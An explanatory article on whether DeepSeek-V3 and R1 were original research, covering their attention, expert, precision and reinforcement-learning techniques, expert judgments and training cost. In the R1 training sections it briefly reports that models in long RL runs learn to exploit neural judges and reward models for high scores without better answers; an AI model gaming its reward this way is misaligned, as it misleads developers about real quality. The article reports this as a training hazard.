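# DeepSeek-V3 and R1: original research or derivative engineering?

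## Up to December 2024: the techniques behind DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek is a Chinese company, based in Hangzhou, that builds large language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It publishes the models' weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run them. On December 26, 2024, it released DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, and in January 2025 it released DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers. Both came close to the best American models at the time, and DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million. Researchers and rival companies have since disagreed about how much of this was original research and how much was skilled reworking of ideas, and perhaps of outputs, from American laboratories. According to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, R1 has exactly the same architecture as V3, so the technical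 dispute starts with V3.

### The company and its staff

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI in its trading. Liang Wenfeng, who founded both, studied artificial intelligence at Zhejiang University. High-Flyer bought a large number of Nvidia chips in 2021, before the American export controls, and set up DeepSeek as a separate company in May 2023. According to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, High-Flyer funded DeepSeek itself because outside investors showed little interest.

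Most of the staff trained in China. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of the people who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. Of 201 authors with known affiliations, 111 (55%) had only ever belonged to Chinese institutions, and 49 had at some point belonged to an American one. Their Hoover Institution update of June 2026 covers 356 authors of seven papers and finds a similar share with purely Chinese careers, 53.5%. The counts come from OpenAlex, a catalog of research publications that may mix up people with the same name. Liang's record is an example. The 2025 study has him moving back and forth between China and the United States, while a 2024 profile describes a career spent in China. Such mistakes usually add foreign affiliations, so the true share of homegrown researchers may be higher.

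The profile introduces a July 2024 interview with Liang, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* presents in English. Liang said people often put Chinese AI a year or two behind American AI, but "the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation." He said most Chinese companies built on the architecture of Llama, Meta's open model, which he considered two generations behind the frontier in efficiency. He called the innovations in DeepSeek-V2, which his company had released that May, "quite ordinary" by American standards, and said they surprised Silicon Valley because they came from a Chinese company.

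"Original" can mean several things here, and people on opposite sides of the dispute often have different ones in mind. Four tests keep them apart:

- priority: who published the idea first;
- contribution: how much the idea improved the model or lowered its cost;
- independence: whether the result depended on the outputs of a rival's model;
- adoption: whether other laboratories took the idea up.

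Whether DeepSeek worked independently matters little for V3's architecture, since nobody can copy a memory layout from a chatbot's answers, but it does matter for the training data, where the presence of text from OpenAI's models became a separate dispute.

### Attention and the key-value cache

V3 is a Transformer, the standard design for language models since 2017. Each token passes through 61 layers, and in each layer a step called attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The layer computes three vectors (lists of numbers) for each token: a query, a key and a value. For a new token, the model compares the query with the keys of all earlier tokens, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. Each layer has 128 attention heads, which do this in parallel with different learned matrices. Each head's keys and values are 128 numbers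 long.

The keys and values of earlier tokens never change, so the model stores them in a key-value cache. The cache grows with the text, and the chip has to read all of it for every new token. In their retrospective *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, DeepSeek engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) identify these memory reads as the main bottleneck in generating text, because the chip can calculate much faster than its memory can deliver the data.

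Google researchers had already published two remedies. In multi-query attention (2019), all heads share a single key and value. In grouped-query attention (2023), each group of heads shares a key and value. Both save memory by giving up some of the variety among heads.

Multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek introduced with V2, keeps a separate key and value for every head but stores them in compressed form. With V3's sizes it works as follows:

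1. The layer multiplies the token's input vector, 7,168 numbers long, by a learned matrix. The result is a "latent" vector *c* of 512 numbers.
2. The cache stores *c* in place of the 128 keys and 128 values.
3. Further learned matrices expand *c* into a key and a value for each head.
4. The layer also computes one extra key of 64 numbers, which all heads share and which carries the token's position in the text. The cache stores this too.
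5. Each head adds its score for content to its score for position, divides by √(128 + 64), and goes on as in ordinary attention.

The method depends on the extra key. If a head's expansion matrix is *U*, its key is *Uc*, and the score for a query *q* is *q*ᵀ(*Uc*), which equals (*U*ᵀ*q*)ᵀ*c*. The model can therefore apply *U*ᵀ to the query once and compare the result directly with the stored vectors, without rebuilding the old keys. Rotary embedding, the usual way of marking position, prevents this because it rotates each key by an angle that depends on the token's position, which puts a different rotation between *q* and *U* for every token. DeepSeek left *c* unrotated and moved the rotation into the extra 64-number key.

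The savings follow from simple counting. For 128 heads of size 128:

| Design | Numbers stored per token and layer |
|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 |
| Grouped-query attention, 8 groups | 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 |
| MLA | 512 + 64 = 576 |
| Multi-query attention | 2 × 1 × 128 = 256 |

MLA thus stores 1/57 as much as ordinary attention. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) gives the same ratio, in bytes. Over all 61 layers, at two bytes per number, V3 needs about 70 kilobytes per token. A text of 128,000 tokens, about the longest V3 accepts, therefore takes 9 gigabytes, compared with 512 gigabytes for ordinary attention.

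But large open models no longer used ordinary attention by then, and V3's advantage over the grouped-query models of the time was much smaller. Zhao and colleagues give 327 kilobytes per token for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 for Llama-3.1 405B, which are 4.7 and 7.3 times V3's figure. Turning a smaller cache into faster service also takes work. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) gives only theoretical savings for V3, because problems with the MLA software prevented a measurement.

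The best-known figure for MLA's memory saving is 93.3%, from the DeepSeek-V2 paper of May 2024. The paper compares V2 with DeepSeek 67B, the company's previous large model, which already used grouped-query attention with eight groups. DeepSeek 67B stored 95 × 2,048 = 194,560 numbers per token across its 95 layers, and V2 stores 60 × 576 = 34,560 across its 60, a cut of 82%. The rest of the saving came from rounding, since V2 kept each number in about 6 bits where the older model used 16. The 93.3% therefore overstates what MLA itself saved over grouped-query attention. Patel and colleagues present it as the saving "versus standard attention", but that saving would be 98.2%, because V2 has the same head and latent sizes as V3.

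Multi-query attention stores even less in memory than MLA, so the case for MLA also depends on quality. The V2 paper reports DeepSeek's own ablations, experiments that change one component and hold the rest fixed. According to Sebastian Raschka, who writes technical guides to language models, they show that grouped-query attention did worse than ordinary attention, while MLA did as well and sometimes slightly better. However, colleagues have told Raschka that below roughly 100 billion parameters, grouped-query attention seems to work better than MLA, or is at least easier to tune.

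MLA is DeepSeek's strongest claim to having been first. Low-rank compression of a large matrix was an old technique, and shrinking the cache was already a goal, but combining the compression with a separate position key was new. Liang said in the 2024 interview that a young researcher had surveyed how attention mechanisms were evolving and decided to design an alternative, which a team then needed months to get working.

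### Mixture of experts

After attention, each layer sends the token through a feed-forward network, and together these networks hold most of the model's parameters. In a "dense" model, every token uses the whole network. A mixture of experts (MoE) splits the network into many smaller ones and uses only a few of them for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), every layer after the first three has 256 "routed" experts and one shared expert that processes every token. A router scores the routed experts, picks the eight with the highest scores, and adds their weighted outputs to the shared expert's output.

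This reduces the computation needed to train and run a large model. Zhao and colleagues calculated that training V3 took about 250 billion arithmetic operations per token, compared with 394 billion for a dense model with 72 billion parameters and 2,448 billion for the Llama model with 405 billion parameters.

The mixture of experts predates DeepSeek. Google researchers used it in language models in 2017 and later scaled it up in a system called GShard. DeepSeek published its variant, DeepSeekMoE, in 2024. It uses more and smaller experts than GShard, including some shared experts that process every token.

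V3's newer contribution concerns balance. If the router keeps choosing the same experts, the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. The conventional cure is an auxiliary loss, a penalty for uneven use that the training process minimizes along with the prediction error. A strong penalty pulls the model away from its real task. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias, a number that the router adds to the expert's score when it picks the top eight, but leaves out when it weights their outputs. After every training step the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raises that of underused ones by the same amount. (V3 did keep a very weak auxiliary loss as a safeguard against extreme imbalance within a single text.)

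DeepSeek compared the two methods on a model of 229 billion parameters. The bias method raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 70.7 to 74.5, and lowered the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 68.3 to 67.2. The usual auxiliary loss enforces balance within each text, while the bias only produces balance across a whole batch of texts, which leaves experts free to specialize by subject. In a smaller experiment in the same report, DeepSeek's researchers tested an auxiliary loss that also worked across the batch. In models of one billion parameters, this loss and the bias both reached a validation loss of 2.253, against 2.258 for the usual auxiliary loss. The gain therefore came from requiring balance only across the batch, which either method can achieve.

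### Predicting more than one token

Language models normally train by predicting the next token. In multi-token prediction, they also predict tokens further ahead, so they learn more from each position in the text. Fabian Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta published the method earlier in 2024, and DeepSeek credits them. Their model predicts several extra tokens in parallel, with an independent output head for each. V3 predicts one extra token, in sequence. A small added module uses the main model's internal state and the next token to predict the token after that, so no token is missing between its input and its prediction. DeepSeek notes that EAGLE, an earlier method for speeding up text generation, follows a similar principle.

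In DeepSeek's ablation at 229 billion parameters, the extra task raised GSM8K from 72.3 to 74.0 and the coding test HumanEval from 44.5 to 53.7, while MMLU fell from 67.5 to 66.6. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the largest gain amounts to about fifteen more problems solved. The speed benefit is clearer. When V3 generates text, the module can draft the second token for the main model to check. Zhao and colleagues report that 80% to 90% of these drafts pass, which makes generation 1.8 times faster. DeepSeek took the idea from Meta, adapted it, and showed that it works in a very large model.

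### Training in 8 bits

Most laboratories trained their models with 16-bit numbers. Eight-bit numbers (FP8) take half the memory and in theory double the speed of multiplication, but they cover a narrow range of sizes, so software scales each block of numbers to fit that range. If a whole matrix shares a single scale, one unusually large value can cause all the others to be scaled down toward zero.

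V3's engineers used much smaller blocks: each group of 128 activations (the intermediate results for a token) has its own scale, and so does each 128-by-128 square of weights. They also found that the H800, the version of Nvidia's H100 chip made for China, adds up 8-bit products with only about 14 bits of precision. In a test with sums of 4,096 terms, this caused errors of up to nearly 2%. They fixed this by moving the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 terms. Attention, the expert router and several other sensitive parts stayed at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss stayed within 0.25% of that of a 16-bit run.

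Whether DeepSeek was the first to train in FP8 depends on what counts as first. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* cites earlier work on low-precision training, and Nvidia's own software already supported FP8. DeepSeek claims to be the first to validate FP8 training on an extremely large model, while Zhao and colleagues make the narrower claim that no large open model had been trained in FP8 before. Patel and colleagues counter that leading American laboratories "have been doing FP8 training for some time", without naming any. Both can be true, because those laboratories rarely publish their methods. DeepSeek's recipe was the first at this scale that outsiders could read and copy, which is very useful to them but does not show that DeepSeek was the first to train this way.

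### Working around slower links

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, in servers of eight. To comply with export rules, Nvidia had cut the speed of the links between chips in a server from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. The network between servers is about four times slower than those links. Slow connections greatly slow the training of a mixture-of-experts model, because each token must travel to the chips that hold its experts. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts across 64 chips in eight servers, and without countermeasures the chips would have spent about as much time communicating as calculating.

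To address this problem, DeepSeek first restricted the router so that each token's eight experts sit in at most four servers. A token crosses the slow network once per server, then reaches its experts over the faster internal links. DeepSeek also wrote a scheduling algorithm, DualPipe, which pairs the forward pass of one batch with the backward pass of another, so that one batch is processed while the other's data is in transit. DualPipe clearly builds on two earlier methods. Chimera (2021) had already fed batches into the pipeline from both ends, and ZeroBubble (2023) had split the backward pass into the same two parts that DualPipe uses. DeepSeek's addition was to combine these techniques so that almost all the expert traffic happens during calculation.

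Sources disagree about how much of a handicap the H800 was. In Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI quotes SemiAnalysis's view that the slower links do not restrict most ways of dividing up the work, including tensor parallelism, which splits single matrices across chips. But DeepSeek's engineers avoided tensor parallelism in training because they found it inefficient on these links. Their account probably deserves more weight, since they used the chips themselves.

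### What outside experts made of V3

Lambert attributed V3's quality to "consistent gains accumulated on careful engineering and decision making". He estimated that only three to five other laboratories had carried out such optimizations well, and said his own team, which builds the open OLMo models, was taking direct inspiration from the report. He also relayed a sceptical view then circulating, that specialists in high-performance computing had long been doing this kind of optimization.

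Patel and colleagues called MLA "a key innovation" that had caught the attention of leading American laboratories. They also credited V3 with using multi-token prediction at a new scale, but saw nothing new in 8-bit training. Academic reviewers have used the word "innovation" more freely. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025) counts the mixture of experts among the innovations, although the idea is years older than DeepSeek.

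None of these experts could say which technique mattered most, and Lambert called the question debatable. V3's base model scored 61.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems, against 49.0 for Llama-3.1 405B, with an eleventh of the active parameters. But DeepSeek had also increased the share of mathematics and code in its training data, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of the lead came from that change. The ablations measure single components on smaller models and mostly show modest effects, which fits Lambert's description better than a single breakthrough would.

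### Who kept the design

MLA spread quickly. Raschka's list of models that use it includes Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Ling 2.5 from China, Mistral Large 3 from France and Sarvam 105B from India. Sarvam's choice is the most informative because the company built two models and used MLA only in the larger one; its 30-billion-parameter model uses grouped-query attention. Kimi K2 uses the whole DeepSeek recipe at a larger scale. It is unknown whether the closed American models use MLA, because their makers do not publish such details.

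Other developers chose different methods. Google's Gemma 4, released in April 2026, keeps the older shared-key designs, and its smallest versions save further memory by reusing keys and values from one layer in the next, as Raschka explains in *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures*. The American company Zyphra developed a method that computes attention directly on the compressed vectors. It reports better results than with MLA at similar compression.

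DeepSeek has also moved on from MLA. MLA shrinks each token's entry but still keeps one entry per token, so a text of a million tokens takes a lot of memory and computation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces it with two methods, used in alternating layers. Compressed Sparse Attention merges the entries of several neighboring tokens into one and lets each new token consult only a selection of the merged entries. Heavily Compressed Attention merges far more tokens into each entry and lets each new token consult all the merged entries. DeepSeek has kept its expert design, DeepSeekMoE, which all 40 layers of *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) still use, while 38 of them use a second version of Compressed Sparse Attention.

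## January 2025: how R1 learned to reason, and what was new in it

R1 has the same architecture as V3, so anything new in it is in the training. DeepSeek released it on January 20, 2025, along with a related model called R1-Zero and a paper on how it had trained both. Both models learned to reason at length mainly through reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts a problem many times and the training software adjusts it toward the attempts that earned a higher reward.

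### What was public before R1

OpenAI had introduced o1, the first well-known model of this kind, in September 2024. The company said it had used RL to teach o1 to reason but did not publish the method. A day after R1's release, Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025) that reasoning had been a major area of industrial research without a founding paper. He added that outsiders had only "potentially misleading blog posts" to go on.

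Some of the ingredients were public, though. In November 2024, Lambert's employer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), had published Tülu 3, a training recipe whose last stage rewarded the model for answers that a program could check. The Tülu 3 paper coined the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", according to Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* (2026). DeepSeek had also put V3 through a round of similar RL in December. On the day R1 came out, the Beijing company Moonshot AI presented Kimi k1.5, another reasoning model trained with RL. DeepSeek therefore can't claim the first reasoning model or the first paper on RL with checkable answers. It may be able to claim originality for the algorithm, the decision to start without example answers, and the scale.

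### GRPO and its relatives

The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), comes from DeepSeekMath, a paper DeepSeek published in February 2024. A program can check an answer only once it is complete, so an answer of thousands of tokens receives a single reward. That reward is of little use without an expected reward to compare it with. The difference between the two is the answer's "advantage".

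The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, the value model, to estimate the expected reward. In GRPO, the model answers the same question several times, and the group's average takes the place of that estimate. For a group of *G* answers with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage of answer *i* is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)) / std(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)

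Suppose a model gives four answers and only one is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer's advantage is −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The software makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. If all four answers are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

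Most of the rest of GRPO comes from PPO, including a "clip" that limits how much one update can change an answer's probability. DeepSeek set this limit very loosely for R1 because tighter limits cut off the training signal for too many tokens. The probability of a good answer had to grow elevenfold before the clip took effect.

The value model in PPO is usually about as large as the model in training, so dropping it saves a lot of memory and computation. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, also argue that a value model copes badly with long reasoning, since it has to predict the final reward from a half-finished text that the model may later revise. But their own comparison, on a DeepSeek coding model with 16 billion parameters, shows no large difference in quality. PPO did much worse than GRPO on mathematics problems with the usual value of a setting called λ, 0.95, and nearly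 caught up at 1.0. (At 1.0, PPO compares the actual final reward with the value model's estimate, which is close to what GRPO does with the group average.)

An independent test supports this. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms on the same 2,000 competition problems. The share of new problems the model solved at the first attempt rose from 10.2% to between 23.8% and 28.1%, depending on the algorithm. GRPO reached 25.1% and PPO 26.8%. The best result came from REINFORCE leave-one-out, which also compares answers within a group and which other researchers had described in 2019.

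In REINFORCE leave-one-out, the expected reward for an answer is the average of the *other* answers' rewards. In the example above, the correct answer gets 1 − 0 = 1 and each wrong one gets 0 − 1/3 = −0.33. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that subtracting the whole group's average gives the same numbers up to a constant factor, here 4/3. The group baseline was therefore about five years old when DeepSeek published GRPO. GRPO added division by the standard deviation and, in the DeepSeekMath version, division of each answer's contribution by its length.

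Liu and colleagues argue that both divisions distort the training. Dividing by length gives each token of a long wrong answer a smaller penalty than each token of a short one, so the model drifts toward long wrong answers. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. With 16 answers per question, a question with one correct answer gets about twice the weight of a question with eight. When they dropped both divisions in training a small Qwen model, its wrong answers became much shorter and its accuracy held up. They found the same length bias in all five open-source PPO programs they checked, so the mistake was not unique to DeepSeek. It is unclear how much the length bias affected R1, because the formula in the R1 paper leaves out the division by length.

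GRPO's contribution was mostly practical. It reduced the computing resources needed for RL on a very large model and made the training easier to set up. Lambert similarly wrote in Interconnects that the rewards and the data matter most and that many details of the RL are interchangeable.

### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning without examples

DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to V3's base model, which had only learned to predict text. Developers normally begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Guo and colleagues skipped this step because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They used a short template that instructed the model to put its reasoning and its answer in separate pairs of tags, with no advice on how to reason.

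The model earned rewards under fixed rules, for correct results and for keeping to the format. A program checked results by comparing them with a reference answer or by running code against test cases. DeepSeek avoided using another neural network as the judge because models in long RL runs find ways to get high scores from such a judge without giving better answers. Fixed rules also limited the subject matter to what a program could reliably check, so the roughly 26,000 mathematics questions included no proofs.

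Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, so the 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million answers. DeepSeek initially limited answers to 32,768 tokens. When it doubled the limit after step 8,200, both accuracy and answer length jumped. Lambert noted that his team had normally trained its Tülu 3 models for hundreds of such steps.

The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a set of 30 hard problems for high-school students. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking a majority vote among several answers raised it to 86.7%. Its answers grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. In a famous example, an intermediate version interrupted its algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again.

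R1-Zero was awkward to use, however. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and it followed instructions poorly.

### The four stages of R1

To turn this into a usable product, DeepSeek went back to V3's base model and trained it in four stages:

1. *Supervised warm-up.* R1-Zero generated solutions to thousands of problems, and DeepSeek kept the correct and readable ones. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, V3 rewrote more after their example, and people checked the results. The base model then learned to imitate these texts.
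2. *RL for reasoning.* This used much the same settings as R1-Zero, plus a reward for staying in one language. That reward slightly lowered the model's scores, but DeepSeek kept it for the sake of readability.
3. *Broader supervised fine-tuning.* The model from the previous stage produced many solutions, and DeepSeek selected good ones for another round of imitation. The mix had about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other general tasks.
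4. *RL for general use.* This combined checkable problems with reward models that had learned what people find helpful and harmless. DeepSeek used the reward models only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model began to exploit them in longer runs.

Guo and colleagues tested the model after every stage:

| Test | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
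| AIME 2024 (%) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science (%) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces, competitive programming (rating) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| IF-Eval, following instructions (%) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, user preference (%) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

R1's four training stages brought the largest gains in programming and in pleasing users. In mathematics and science, R1-Zero was about as good as R1, and it scored higher on GPQA. RL could therefore produce most of R1's mathematical ability without examples to imitate.

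R1 roughly matched o1. In DeepSeek's own comparison, R1 scored slightly higher than o1 on AIME 2024 (79.8% to 79.2%) and MATH-500 (97.3% to 96.4%), but lower on GPQA Diamond (71.5% to 75.7%). Lambert thought R1 was "in the ballpark" but would still have bet that o1 was more useful, because he considered OpenAI less inclined to tune its models for test scores. Yue and colleagues call R1 the first open-weight model to match or surpass o1.

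### Did RL create the reasoning?

DeepSeek presented R1-Zero as a case of "self-evolution", in which the model developed advanced strategies because it had the right incentives. This is the paper's boldest scientific claim, and other researchers soon tested it.

Liu and colleagues ran V3's base model on 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and found that it already reflected on its own work in a fair number of answers, with phrases such as "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking." R1-Zero reflected more often and correctly answered most of the questions the base model got wrong, but the reflection itself did not clearly help. For each question on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, they drew 100 answers and compared those with and without reflection. On nearly half of these questions, the answers with reflection were no more accurate. RL therefore did not create the "aha moment", although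 it greatly improved the results. DeepSeek acknowledges one likely source of the habit in V3's training text, which contained a lot of worked mathematics and code, including answers that OpenAI's models had written and others had posted online.

Yue and colleagues asked whether RL enables a model to solve problems that its base model cannot. A base model may find a solution only once in a hundred tries, so they measured pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Qwen2.5-7B solved 10.2% of 821 competition problems at the first attempt and 69.1% within 256 attempts. After 450 steps of GRPO, it solved 28.3% at the first attempt but only 63.9% within 256. Given repeated attempts at the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the base model answered 23 correctly and an RL-trained version answered 19, all among those 23. Lucky guesses explain little of the base model's success.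 When the team read the reasoning behind its rarest successes on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, they found a sound solution for 24 of 25 problems.

Yue and colleagues concluded that RL only makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach, whereas a model that had learned from R1's written-out reasoning beat its base model at every *k*. This is strong evidence about small and medium-sized models, but they tested no model larger than 32 billion parameters and did not test V3's base model or R1-Zero.

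Later work disputes what the falling pass@256 means. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the fall to training that goes on too long. If a model solves a problem once in eight tries, it is practically certain to solve it within 256, so further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256 and can only narrow the range of solutions the model tries. In the team's runs with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy at the first attempt on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. When the team trained only on problems with no success in eight tries, pass@256 rose above the base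 model's level on the harder tests. Failing 256 times does not prove that a problem is out of reach, but the results show that a fall in pass@256 can hide real gains on some problems.

The line between "more reliable" and "new" is also somewhat blurry. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning shrinks exponentially with its length. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a 20-step solution about once in 87 tries, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds more than a third of the time. Improving familiar steps can therefore let a model solve problems it almost never solved before.

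The cleanest experiment is in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025). They trained models of 100 million parameters from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems of two to ten operations, so they knew exactly what the base model had seen. On problems of that length, RL improved the first attempt but not pass@128. On longer problems, it raised pass@128, provided the RL training used problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally. Training on much harder problems failed because the model almost never earned a reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable sequence of problems can overcome this obstacle.

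Studies of the models' internal workings have also produced conflicting results. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model through 13 checkpoints of RL and found no change in how it represented arithmetic mistakes. But its accuracy rose by only 3.3 percentage points, so there was little change to explain. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were absent early in RL and present at the end.

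Together, these studies suggest that RL mostly strengthens what a base model can already do, and extends it when the problems lie just beyond its current ability. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, also attributes many of the conflicting findings to how well the base model already fits the task. DeepSeek reaches a similar conclusion in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version published in *Nature* in September 2025. It states that base models "inherently have substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks" and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computation can unlock it. The rise from 15.6% to 77.9% is real, and no one had publicly shown that RL alone could achieve it in a model of this size, though describing it as self-evolution overstates the result.

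### How experts judged it

Lambert called R1 a true replication of o1. He described the supervised warm-up and the large-scale RL for reasoning as "scaled-up versions of ideas people have been discussing extensively", and the two later stages as new applications of known techniques. He still considered the paper a turning point because it gave the field its first clear public recipe.

In February 2025 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called DeepSeek's work probably the best he had seen from China, but said that it used known techniques and contained no new scientific advance. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told *Nature* that September that almost all of the year's research on RL in language models might have drawn on R1 in some way.

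These judgments are compatible, since Hassabis was talking about whether the ideas were new and Sun about their adoption. Hassabis was largely right about the individual techniques, because group baselines, checkable rewards and the selection of good answers for further training all predate R1. But techniques known inside Google or OpenAI are not necessarily public knowledge. Lambert mentions rumors that OpenAI had also trained o1 without supervised examples. If the rumors are true, R1-Zero repeated an unpublished result, and DeepSeek was only the first to demonstrate it publicly.

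### What laboratories still take from R1

In his 2026 review with Finbarr Timbers, a former Ai2 colleague, Lambert counts R1 among the two to four "canonical" recipes since 2022. Before R1, most of the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning, and RL refined the result at the end. R1 made RL the main source of improvement and used supervised training to prepare the model for RL and consolidate the results. Most leading developers with published recipes also dropped direct preference optimization, a simpler method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

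Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, from June 2026, was still trained much like R1. Microsoft trained three specialist models with RL, combined them through supervised fine-tuning on their reasoning, and finished with another long round of RL. Other companies have changed the later stages. Mixing mathematics, programming and work with software tools in one RL run tends to improve one skill at the expense of another. For MiMo Flash V2, Xiaomi therefore trained about six specialists, then had a single general model write its own answers and adjusted it, token by token, toward what the relevant specialist would have written. DeepSeek adopted this method for V4, with more than ten specialists, and Nvidia adopted it for Nemotron 3 Ultra. According to Interconnects, each specialist is still trained much like R1.

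For OLMo 3, Ai2 added reasoning to the older Tülu 3 sequence rather than rebuilding the recipe, which was simpler for a small organization. Lambert thinks this approach has less potential, but he doubts that R1's heavier use of RL would have helped models of OLMo's size, roughly 7 to 30 billion parameters.

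## December 2024 to September 2025: what the models cost to train

The best-known number in the dispute is $5.576 million, DeepSeek's stated cost of training V3, from a table in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens of text took 2.664 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, where a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour. Preparing the model for longer texts took another 119,000 GPU-hours, and the fine-tuning afterwards took 5,000. DeepSeek calculated the cost by multiplying the total, 2.788 million GPU-hours, by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour, rather than taking it from the company's accounts.

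DeepSeek's researchers wrote that the sum covers only the official training run and excludes "the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments". The 5,000 hours of fine-tuning look small because V3 learned some of its reasoning from the outputs of an early model in the R1 series. The table leaves out the work of building that model, as Nathan Lambert pointed out in Interconnects.

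### How the figure spread

The number became famous a month later, after R1 came out. On January 27, 2025, Nvidia's shares lost about 17% of their value, or $589 billion. CNBC's *DeepSeek's hardware spend could be as high as $500 million* (2025) describes the industry and Wall Street as fixated that week on "a single number: $6 million". Many people took it for the cost of R1, which DeepSeek had not yet published. Others compared it with everything American companies were spending on AI. In *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, Charles Mok of Stanford objected to this comparison because it sets the rental value of one training run against the cost of buying chips and building data centers.

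R1's low price added to the impression that DeepSeek's models were cheap to train. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Epoch AI attributes most of that difference to OpenAI's profit margins, and Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis think DeepSeek was selling at cost to win customers. The price gap is therefore weak evidence of what either company spent on training.

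### Could 2,048 chips have done it?

Some critics suspected that DeepSeek had understated the run itself. Epoch AI tested this with a standard estimate. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter and token, two for the model's prediction and four for working out how to adjust the parameters. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, that makes

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

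Epoch assumed that an H800 can perform 1.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. At full speed, 2,048 of them would finish DeepSeek's main training run in a little over 12 days. The run took about 54 days, so the chips worked at roughly 23% of their theoretical speed.

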